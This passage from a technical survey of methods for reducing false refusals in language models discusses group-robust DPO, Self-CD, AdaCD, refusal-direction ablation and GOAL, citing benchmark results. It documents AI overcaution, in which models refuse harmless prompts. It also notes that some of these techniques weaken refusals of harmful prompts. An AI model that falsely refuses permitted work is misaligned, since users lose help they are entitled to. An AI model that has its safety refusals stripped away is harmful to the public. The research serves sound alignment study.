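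Ordinary DPO can already reduce false refusals, so a group-robust version would have to improve on it. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, a model trained with SFT on a small set of checked examples falsely refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

### The group-robust version

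Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace DPO's average loss with the loss of the worst group. For $K$ groups with separate sets of pairs $\mathcal{D}_g$, group-robust DPO (GR-DPO) solves

$$\min_\pi \max_{g} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g) = \min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g),$$

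where the weights $\alpha_g$ are not negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The algorithm alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Draw a pair at random from all $N$ pairs. A group with $N_g$ pairs comes up with probability $N_g/N$.
2. Raise that group's weight according to the pair's loss $\ell$: $\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp(\eta_\alpha \tfrac{N}{N_g}\, \ell)$.
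3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model with the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \tfrac{N}{N_g}\, \alpha_g \nabla_\theta \ell$.

(The paper's own description of the algorithm drops the minus sign from the loss, which would reverse both updates if a programmer copied it literally.)

The algorithm for group DRO draws every group equally often. Group-robust preference optimization draws small groups rarely and compensates with the factor $N/N_g$. In the toy dataset, a harmless prompt with a trigger would come up once in 100 draws and count 100 times, while a harmful prompt with a trigger would count 2.2 times. Each group's influence is right on average but varies widely between steps. In Ramesh and colleagues' convergence proof, which holds for convex losses, the number of steps required for a given accuracy grows with $N$ divided by the size of the smallest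 group, so the toy dataset would need 25 times as many steps as four groups of equal size.

### Experiments on worst-group performance

Ramesh and colleagues tested GR-DPO itself only on synthetic data. They generated 300 pairs from two invented groups with different preferences and trained a four-parameter model. When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80%), GR-DPO had a slightly lower worst-group loss than DPO with weights inversely proportional to group size. The gap was much larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

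The paper's language model experiment used a variant of identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO replaces DPO's loss with $(h_\pi - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so a pair stops changing the model once its margin reaches a target. The groups were people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 survey questions each. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, was trained to prefer the most popular answer in the named country over another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and ranked more of the worst group's pairs correctly. The paper shows these results in graphs, without exact figures.

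The algorithm gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weights that favored smaller groups would have given it the least influence.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, report exact figures for a closely related method that reweights only the groups and includes GR-DPO as a special case. They built preference pairs from a dataset of emotional texts, found six groups by clustering, and changed the mix of groups between training and testing. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for DPO and 76.8% for the group-only method. With Llama-3.2-1B, both scored 83.4%. Adaptive weights therefore do not always help, and Ramesh and colleagues themselves expect no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult.

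### Four groups of refusal pairs

In refusal training, a refusal would be preferred to a harmful answer for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer would be preferred to a refusal for harmless prompts. Dividing both kinds of pairs by whether the prompt contains a trigger gives the four groups of the toy dataset. In the survey experiment, Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, which tells the model whose opinion to give. Refusal training cannot do this because the model has to work out for itself whether a prompt is harmful, so the group labels can affect only how much weight each group gets in training.

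The table shows the group weights over three rounds with invented losses. Each weight starts at 0.25, the step size is 2, and every weight changes once per round.

| Group | Error that its weight reduces | Loss in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Weight after rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger | compliance with openly harmful requests | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.17 |
| Harmful, without trigger | compliance with harmful requests in innocent words | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.27, 0.37, 0.39 |
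| Harmless, with trigger | false refusal of borderline prompts | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.49, 0.45, 0.39 |
| Harmless, without trigger | false refusal of ordinary prompts | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.05 |

In round 1, the model does worst on borderline prompts, so their weight nearly doubles and their loss falls. The model also becomes more willing to answer anything that contains a trigger, and the loss on openly harmful requests triples. After round 3, the harmful requests have the highest loss but less than half the weight of the borderline prompts, because the weights depend on the sum of all past losses. If the losses stayed the same, the harmful requests would take two more rounds to overtake the borderline prompts in weight. Like group DRO, GR-DPO needs early stopping or strong regularization to have any effect on a large network, but a developer who stopped after round 3 would keep a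 model that had become less safe.

Harmful pairs are also hard to collect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a set of 58,272 pairs for the open model Apertus, of which only 5,088 have harmful prompts. The researchers used only harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had written itself, and for most harmful prompts it had never written one. GR-DPO would correct the imbalance in numbers by multiplying the loss on each harmful pair by 11.5 and on each harmless pair by 1.1. It cannot correct for the missing prompts, which the model already refuses, because no group's loss would rise if the model began to comply with them. A developer could fill the gap with harmful answers from another model, but the researchers chose not to.

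### The highest loss may not mean the most errors

DPO's loss measures how far a model has moved from its reference, so a model can improve a lot on a group where it started out badly and still do badly on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can only refuse or answer, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. SFT has taught it the trigger rule, so it refuses 97.8% of harmless prompts with a trigger and 9.3% of those without one. DPO then raises the log-odds of answering by 5 for prompts with a trigger and by 3 for the others.

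| Harmless prompts | Refused before DPO | Refused after DPO | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 97.8% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Without trigger | 9.3% | 0.5% | 0.55 |

GR-DPO would put more weight on the prompts without a trigger, where the problem is nearly solved.

Response length distorts the comparison too. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a small change per token adds up to a large margin on a long response. For example, a harmful prompt might have a preferred 10-token refusal and a rejected 200-token answer, while a programming question has a preferred 20-token answer and a rejected 10-token refusal. If training raises the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.05 and lowers that of every rejected token by the same amount, the margins are 10.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the losses are 0.30 and 0.62, although the model has changed equally per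 token on both prompts. This problem could not appear in Ramesh and colleagues' survey experiment, because every response was a single letter.

A developer could avoid both distortions by updating the group weights from measured error rates. Every few hundred steps, the model would answer held-out prompts from each group, and the group's rate of false refusals or unsafe compliance would replace its DPO loss in the weight update. The gradient would still come from the preference pairs.

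Wrong labels can capture the weights, as they can in group DRO. In the earlier example with five harmful prompts among the 15 labeled "harmless, with trigger", a model that handles all 15 correctly with $\beta h$ at 3 in the right direction has a loss of 1.05 on that group and about 0.05 on correctly labeled groups. Ramesh and colleagues offer a partial safeguard, a mixture of fixed weights $\mu_g$ and adaptive ones:

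$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\,\alpha_g.$$

With $\chi = 0.5$ and four equal fixed weights, each group's weight would stay between 0.125 and 0.625. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

### Setting costs between the two errors

The maximum treats a given loss on harmful prompts as no worse than the same loss on harmless ones, though most developers would consider an unsafe answer worse than a false refusal. One remedy is to multiply each group's loss by a cost $c_g$ before taking the maximum:

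$$\min_\pi \max_g\; c_g\, L_g(\pi).$$

Penalizing errors on harmful and benign prompts differently changes how cautious a model is but does not make it rely on the trigger again. With equal penalties, a model whose only input is the trigger does best by refusing half of all prompts, as under group DRO. If errors on harmful prompts are penalized ten times as heavily, it does best by refusing about 84%, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger.

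The maximum also ignores how often each kind of prompt occurs. Half of the prompts to the programming assistant described earlier were harmless and contained a trigger, and 4% were harmful and contained one. If an unsafe answer is ten times as bad as a false refusal, a one-percentage-point rise in either group's error rate does similar damage, since $0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$ and $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. A developer who wants the lowest expected damage should minimize the average error rate, weighted by each group's frequency and the severity of its errors, rather than the maximum.

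Safe RLHF, from Dai and colleagues (2024), sets a limit on harm instead of a cost. As Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, describe it, the method trains one model to score helpfulness ($R$) and another to score harm ($C$), and then maximizes helpfulness subject to a constraint on harm. In general form,

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \;\text{ subject to }\; \mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d).$$

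The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while harm exceeds the limit $d$ and shrinks once harm is below it. Choosing among three hypothetical models illustrates the difference from GR-DPO.

| Model | False refusals | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% |
| B | 12% | 1% |
| C | 3% | 8% |

Minimizing the larger error selects A. Limiting unsafe compliance to 1% selects B, and so does giving it ten times the weight. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, because a developer can state it as a rate. But a limit on the average rate can hide a high rate in one group. In the toy dataset, a 1% limit allows five unsafe answers to the 500 harmful prompts. If all five were to harmful prompts without a trigger, the model would comply with 10% of that group. Setting a separate limit for each harmful group would prevent this.

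Liang and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF can make models overly cautious. They compared it with a simple form of DPO that prefers the more helpful response if both are safe and the less harmful one otherwise, and used GPT-4o to score the responses. Their results support the claim on one model but not on another.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | 3.4 | 8.5 |
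| Mistral-7B | simple DPO | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | simple DPO | 5.6 | 6.5 |

These scores do not measure false refusals directly, and Liang and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own.

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) is closer to GR-DPO. According to Ramesh and colleagues, it trains a separate reward model for each group of people, then trains the chatbot to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. If the groups were harmful and harmless prompts, their rewards would not be directly comparable. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reward for harmless prompts would fit the preference data equally well but make harmful prompts look like the worst group. The developer would have to fix a common zero point, for example by giving a reward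 of 0 to a bare refusal of a harmless prompt and to a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. GR-DPO avoids this problem because its loss contains only reward differences.

### Noisy pairs and shifts inside a group

Group weights do not change the pairs within each group, so they do not help with wrong preferences or new kinds of prompts. Several versions of DPO address wrong preferences. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) lists Dr. DPO among methods that explicitly model uncertainty in the training signal, and Jian and Yang say Dr. DPO targets noise in individual responses and in pairs. Combining noise robustness with group DRO is awkward because a high loss can come from a neglected group or from wrong labels.

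Jian and Yang's method, from October 2026, handles three kinds of change at once. At the group level, the weights can move only a limited distance from the groups' shares of the training data. If the limit were 0.1, the ten harmless toy prompts with a trigger could rise from 1% of the weight to at most 11%. The limit keeps a noisy group from dominating training, but it also restricts the correction for a neglected one. At the prompt level, training shifts each prompt's numerical representation, up to a set distance, in the direction that most increases the loss, much as Jo and colleagues do for classifiers.

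At the preference level, the method assumes that up to a share $\rho$ of a group's preferences might be reversed. With $m = \beta h_\pi$, the loss on a pair becomes

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho \max(m, 0),$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for $\rho$ below one half. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but with $\rho = 0.05$ the best value of $m$ is 2.9. For refusals, a developer might want a larger $\rho$ for borderline prompts, whose labels are less certain. That would bias the group weights, because the lowest possible loss also rises with $\rho$. It is 0.20 at $\rho = 0.05$ and 0.64 at $\rho = 1/3$, so the group with the larger $\rho$ could look worst even after the model had learned it as well as possible.

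The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the emotion data. The combined test changes the mix of groups, replaces words in the prompts with synonyms, and alters the preferences.

| Training | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | Combined shift, average | Combined shift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
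| Group weights only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Prompt changes only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| All three levels | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Most of the gain came from protecting against changes in the prompts, while group weights alone did no better than DPO. The groups came from automatic clustering, so they may not have matched any real difference in difficulty. But if the result held for refusals, it would be a reason to add new and varied borderline prompts rather than improve the weights on existing ones.

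### The nearest experiments in refusal training

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot with group DRO or GR-DPO using harmful and harmless prompts as the groups. Ramesh and colleagues suggest helpful and harmful examples as possible groups but do not test them. They note that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier trained a reward model using a parameter that sets the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

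The closest use of these groups is in *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, which applies group DRO to a DistilBERT classifier. Its 12 groups pair each of six varieties of English with a toxic or benign label. The problems of response length and reference models do not arise for a classifier.

Chatbot developers have instead treated each kind of prompt in its own fixed way. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), where GRPO stands for the unrelated group relative policy optimization, prioritizes safety in its reward for harmful prompts. Its reward for harmless prompts includes a minimum over the response's scores, so a safe but useless refusal cannot earn a high reward. It penalizes moving away from the starting model only on harmless prompts.

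In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) cite group DRO but use groups differently. Safety data often includes harmful requests disguised as role-play or translation tasks, so a model can learn to refuse the disguise itself. They put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of disguise and treat all versions of one request as a group. At the point where the model must decide whether to refuse, they compute a score for refusing minus a score for answering. One added loss term penalizes differences in this score within a group, and another pushes the group's average toward refusing if the request is harmful and toward answering if it is harmless.

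The table compares this method with the original models and with ordinary SFT on refusals. The first column of figures shows the percentage of reworded harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model refused, and the other columns show false refusals.

| Model and training | Harmful prompts refused | OR-Bench, hard | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 22.1 | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal SFT | 36.0 | 78.9 | 14.4 |
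| Qwen2.5-7B, grouped by request | 46.7 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 30.5 | 30.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal SFT | 53.5 | 75.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grouped by request | 42.2 | 38.9 | 12.9 |

On Qwen, the method made the model safer than ordinary refusal training did and caused fewer false refusals on OR-Bench, though the model refused slightly more of XSTest's safe prompts. On Llama, it avoided most of the false refusals that SFT added on OR-Bench but also lost about half of the gain in safety.

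## Contrastive decoding to reduce false refusals

Debiasing methods usually change how a model is trained, but contrastive decoding changes only how the system chooses each next token. The system computes two probability distributions for the token, one of which favors an unwanted behavior more strongly, and uses the difference between them to correct the choice.

### Subtracting one distribution from another

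Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method to make generated text less repetitive. They compared a large model, the expert, with a small one, the amateur, and scored each possible token $v$ by

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(v) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(v).$$

Small models produce more repetition than large ones, so repetitive tokens get low scores. But scoring by the difference alone can favor nonsense tokens. In one example, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$, but the amateur gave it a far lower one, so it scored higher than any sensible token. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that the expert rates at least a tenth as probable as its top token.

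### Self-CD

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to false refusals. Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), runs one model twice on the same question, first with a system prompt that stresses safety and then without it. If $z_s$ and $z_0$ are the two sets of scores for the next token, the system chooses from

$$\text{softmax}\big(z_s - \alpha\,(z_s - z_0)\big),$$

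where $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. An invented example with only three possible tokens shows the effect on the first word of a response to "How do I kill a Python process?"

| Token | With safety prompt | Without | Difference in log-probability | Result, $\alpha = 1$ | Result, $\alpha = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 90% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 9% |
| "To" | 8% | 30% | −1.32 | 30% | 60% |
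| "Sure" | 2% | 10% | −1.61 | 10% | 31% |

At $\alpha = 2.5$, the score of "Sorry" is $-0.11 - 2.5 \times 0.41 = -1.12$ and that of "To" is $-2.53 + 2.5 \times 1.32 = 0.78$, so the response now most likely begins with "To". At $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction only cancels the effect of the safety prompt. Larger values make refusal less likely than removing the prompt would.

Shi and colleagues justify the subtraction with measurements on two chat models, which they asked to label XSTest prompts as safe or unsafe. Words such as "kill" influenced the label about equally in safe and unsafe sentences, and the safety prompt increased their influence in every layer. The researchers infer that the safety prompt strengthens an existing shortcut, so the difference between the runs with and without it should reveal the shortcut.

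The tests of Self-CD used $\alpha = 2.5$ and eight open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On XSTest's safe prompts, the models refused 37% on average with the safety prompt, 21% without it and 4.8% with Self-CD. On OKTest, the study's own set of 300 safe questions with harmful-sounding words, the figures were 28%, 14% and 7%. A developer could therefore get about half of the improvement on XSTest by removing the safety prompt, without contrastive decoding.

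The evidence on harmful prompts was weaker. Shi and colleagues compared pairs of responses, one generated with Self-CD and one without, and judged them nearly equal in safety, but they did not report how many harmful prompts the models refused.

### The link to the product of experts

A product of experts adds the shortcut's log-probabilities to the main model's during training so that the main model need not learn them. Contrastive decoding starts with a model that has already learned the shortcut and subtracts an estimate of it. For an ensemble on every token, rearranging the formula gives the main model's distribution:

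$$P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \hat P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \left[\frac{P_b(v \mid x^b, y_{<t})}{P_b(v \mid y_{<t})}\right]^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the ensemble's prediction and $P_b$ is the shortcut-only model's. If $s$ is the safety prompt, Self-CD computes

$$P_{\text{Self-CD}}(v) \;\propto\; P(v \mid s, x, y_{<t}) \left[\frac{P(v \mid s, x, y_{<t})}{P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]^{-\alpha}.$$

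Each formula divides a prediction by a ratio that measures the effect of a cue. The cue is the trigger word in the ensemble and the safety prompt in Self-CD. The Self-CD ratio therefore measures how much more cautious the prompt makes the model, whatever the reason for the caution.

In the toy dataset, the trigger multiplies the odds of refusing by 45. If an ordinary model refuses a harmless prompt with probability 90%, dividing the odds by 45 lowers that probability to 17%. Dividing the odds also makes correct refusals less likely, as ensemble training does.

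Unlike ensemble training, subtraction doesn't change what the model has learned. If ordinary training produced a model that relies only on the trigger rule, dividing its odds of refusal by 45 would still leave it refusing half of all prompts with a trigger, harmful or not. The method therefore works only if the model can already tell harmful prompts from safe ones. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) gives some evidence that chat models can. A simple comparison of Llama-2-7B's internal activations separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts almost as well as GPT-4 did (F1 scores of 91 and 92), although the paper reported how the cutoff affected results on the same test set.

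The algebra also suggests why no single strength suits every model. Suppose a shortcut adds $k$ to the log-odds of refusing without the safety prompt and $k + m$ with it. If nothing else changes, the correction removes the shortcut exactly when

$$k + m - \alpha m = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{m}.$$

A strength of 2.5 is right only if the shortcut was already 1.5 times as large as the prompt's addition to it. If the prompt barely changes the model, $m$ is small and the required $\alpha$ is large. This fits Shi and colleagues' observation that Self-CD worked best on models whose refusal rates depended most on the safety prompt. On Llama-2-7B, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 38.0% at $\alpha = 1$, 10.0% at 2.5 and 17.2% at 3. They recommended 2.5 after measuring these rates on the same prompts as the main results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated.

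### Refusals that should stand

Self-CD requires no training run, group labels or list of triggers. But the difference between the runs with and without the safety prompt also reflects legitimate caution. If the model refuses "How do I kill a person?" with probability 99.9% with the safety prompt and 99% without it, Self-CD at $\alpha = 2.5$ lowers the probability to about 76%. A system that always takes the most likely token, as in Shi and colleagues' tests, would still refuse, but one that samples would comply about a quarter of the time.

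Howard and colleagues' gate, which returns the most likely response if it is a refusal, would catch such cases but cause some more false refusals. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B without Self-CD, the gate raised the share of XSTest's unsafe prompts refused from 81.6% under ordinary sampling to 85.7%, and lowered the share of safe prompts answered from 94.2% to 92.8%.

In an independent test, Cao and colleagues reimplemented Self-CD on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models and found that it reduced refusals of harmful prompts even without random sampling. On average, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 32.5% to 15.7%, but refusals of its unsafe prompts also fell, from 96.4% to 92.8%. On Malicious, a set of 100 harmful questions, refusals fell from 92.3% to 83.8%. Vicuna-7B had the largest drop on that set, from 76% to 56%. Llama-2-13B's refusal rate there did not fall, but its false refusals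 on XSTest fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 29.6%.

### Adding or subtracting for each prompt

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, try to separate the two cases with Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD). The paper's title is also their system prompt, which replaces the usual safety instructions to provoke as many refusals as possible. At each step, AdaCD checks whether the model's top token is the same with and without this prompt, and whether the model is nearly as confident in it without the prompt. AdaCD makes refusal tokens more likely if both hold, as they usually do for harmful requests, and less likely otherwise.

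Qi and colleagues use the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. Qwen3-8B's most likely first token was "I", the start of a refusal, at 60.8%, while "Kill", the start of an answer, had a probability of 0.87%. The subtraction raised the probability of "Kill" to 90.3%. Li and colleagues' cutoff of a tenth of the top probability would have excluded "Kill", so Qi and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a hundredth. Removing the cutoff produced garbled text, which they also identify as a weakness of Self-CD.

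They then tested several methods on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with the guard model WildGuard as the judge. They measured false refusals on XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest, and correct refusals on three sets of harmful prompts. GPT-4 scored the usefulness of answers to general requests. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Method | False refusals | Correct refusals | Time per token | Usefulness |
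|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.5% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| Self-CD | 21.7% | 93.1% | 1.98 to 2.08 | 3.88 |
| Single-vector ablation | 22.5% | 97.2% | 1.01 to 1.03 | 4.35 |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% | 1.02 to 1.05 | 4.49 |

Self-CD cut false refusals by about a quarter, but the share of harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse rose from 0.5% to 6.9%. AdaCD reduced false refusals more and kept the correct refusals. It corrects only the first ten tokens, where most refusals are determined, which avoids most of the extra computation. When Qi and colleagues always subtracted the correction, false refusals fell further, to 14.8%, but correct refusals fell to 97.5%, so choosing whether to add or subtract for each prompt protects safety.

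These results favor the researchers' own method, and the researchers tried several strengths of it on the same benchmarks. One setting worked on all three models, though the gain varied widely. Gemma still refused 63% of the OR-Bench prompts, down from 79%. WildGuard may also have counted some harmful answers as safe, since refusal phrases can mislead it.

### Removing a direction from the model's activations

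Activation steering changes a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Single-vector ablation, the other method in the table, comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. They average the activations on 128 harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, subtract the average on ordinary harmless prompts, and treat the result as a false-refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$. If $\mathbf{r}$ has length 1, removing it from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ means computing

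$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

The same experiment gives direct evidence that an estimate of the shortcut also captures legitimate caution. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-2-7B answered.

| Change to the model | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench, hard (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Remove the false-refusal direction | 46.1 | 100 |
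| Remove only the part unrelated to correct refusals | 3.1 | 65.6 |

The method in the third row first subtracts from the false-refusal direction whatever it shares with a similar direction for harmful prompts. Across five models, it raised the answer rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts by 13 to 51 percentage points. Compliance with the researchers' main set of harmful prompts changed by −1.5 to +3.8 points, with the largest increase in Llama-2-7B.

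A developer can build the change into the model's weights, so unlike contrastive decoding, it needs no extra computation and remains in place after the weights are released. It still needs tuning. Wang and colleagues found that they had to remove at least 80% of the overlap with the correct-refusal direction to keep three models relatively safe, while removing less was enough for Llama-2-13B.

Cao and colleagues instead classify each prompt from its activations and steer toward or away from refusing. Across the four models on which they tested Self-CD, false refusals on XSTest fell from 32.5% to 7.8%. Correct refusals fell from 96.4% to 92.9% on XSTest but rose from 92.3% to 98.3% on Malicious. The steering also lowered Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.2% to 40.5%. For Vicuna-7B, they set the steering strength separately for each test set, between 1.5 and 3.5,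 which a developer could not do for a chatbot that receives all kinds of prompts.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable because their methods for detecting refusals differ. Cao and colleagues, who searched responses for refusal phrases, found that the unmodified Gemma-2-9B refused 80% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Qi and colleagues, using WildGuard, found 99.5%.

Many recent steering methods aim to add refusals without causing false ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025), for example, learns a correction intended to leave harmless prompts almost unaffected. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that adding an ordinary refusal direction to Qwen2.5-7B lowered compliance with harmful prompts from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also lowered full answers to harmless FalseReject prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM's adjusted direction raised full answers to 61.3% but lost nearly three quarters of the safety gain, since compliance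 with harmful prompts was 27.5%.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares steering with a simpler system that returns a fixed refusal whenever a detector flags a prompt. At the same rate of successful attacks, steering falsely refused 46.3% of hard OR-Bench prompts and the simpler system 47.5%. The original model falsely refused 32.5%. Both systems inherited the detector's mistakes. Steering worked at only one of the strengths tested, because weaker settings did not stop the attacks and stronger ones degraded the text. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that in models that take spoken requests, steering reduced false refusals somewhat but could also reduce correct ones.

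### When reasoning comes before the answer

Most of these methods assume that it is clear early in a response whether it is a refusal. In a reasoning model, a correction to the first ten tokens changes how the reasoning begins but may not affect the conclusion. Qi and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode for their tests, so their results don't show whether AdaCD works with it on. Correcting every token of the reasoning would double the computation again, possibly for thousands of tokens.

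*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found a related problem in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning disrupts simple steering along a refusal direction. A developer could correct only the start of the answer, after the reasoning ends, but by then the model may already have written that the request is harmful. The correction would then have to override that text as well as the trigger.

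## Why refusal training rarely used these methods

Contrastive decoding and activation steering correct a model after training. Debiasing methods for classifiers change the training itself, but researchers have hardly tried them on refusals.

### Direct uses

In October 2026, a search of preprints with one query for group DRO and one for product of experts found no study that used either method to train a chatbot to refuse. This small search left out Just Train Twice, company documents and news reports, so it suggests that these methods were rarely used for refusal training but can't show that they were never used.

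Of the three methods, example reweighting has come closest to direct use in refusal training. Single Token Alignment uses focal weights, and *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* describes a scheme that adjusts the weight of each harmful training example according to its overlap with borderline prompts. The scheme measures this overlap by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

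Researchers cite group DRO more often than they train models with it. Feng and colleagues cite it in their study of guard models, but they corrected the guards by switching off parts of them, without retraining. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a related kind of robustness to DPO, but it protects against a change in people's preferences between training and use.

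Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of group weights in refusal training in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 borderline prompts, then repeated the training with less weight on the harmful ones. The first three result columns show the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered, and the last two show the percentage of harmful prompts that got safe responses.

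| Weight of harmful examples | OR-Bench, hard | XSTest, safe | OKTest | JailbreakBench | Four other harmful sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary SFT) | 66.0 | 89.8 | 92.3 | 96 | 97.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.6 | 90.2 | 96.0 | 91 | 93.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 89.8 | 96.7 | 86 | 87.8 |

Halving the weight raised scores by a few points on two tests of harmless prompts but did not improve the XSTest score, and it lowered both measures of safety by about ten points. In the toy dataset, the same change would halve the odds of refusing any prompt, from 45 to 22.5 with the trigger and from about 0.10 to 0.05 without it. The trigger would still multiply the odds by 441, so the model would become less cautious but rely on the trigger just as much. Weighting with a shortcut-only model instead gives a harmful prompt without the trigger about 42 times the weight of one that contains it. The experiment is therefore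 evidence against weighting by label alone, but not against debiasing.

### What researchers did instead in 2026

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace false refusals to the way training on one prompt spreads to others. When a model trains on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of the same response to another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$ between the two prompts' gradients:

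$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

They measured this similarity on 25 prompts of each type. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them was high at the start of SFT and stayed high throughout, so each refusal the model learned also made it more likely to refuse the harmless prompts. The probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% during training.

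Their remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a stage before SFT. It uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representations of similar examples together and pushes those of different examples apart. The loss separates 250 safe XSTest prompts from 500 harmful prompts at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training then follows.

Chen and colleagues studied the gradients of whole training examples. For harmful prompts with refusals, ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' squared size, compared with 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. Pairing those harmless prompts with refusals raised the figure to 57%, so the repetitive wording of refusals explains part of the concentration. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that stock refusal statements make false refusals worse. The gradients of harmful examples were also more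 similar to the gradient for refusing a borderline prompt than to the gradient for answering it, so learning to refuse harmful prompts can also teach a model to refuse borderline ones.

Their method, GOAL, first finds the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. During training, it removes those directions from the gradient $g$ of each borderline example:

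$$\tilde g = g - V V^{\top} g.$$

The model therefore has to learn to answer borderline prompts through changes that have little to do with refusing harmful ones. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss at the last layer. It does not change the gradients from harmful examples, which protects safety but means that those examples still push the model toward refusing borderline prompts.

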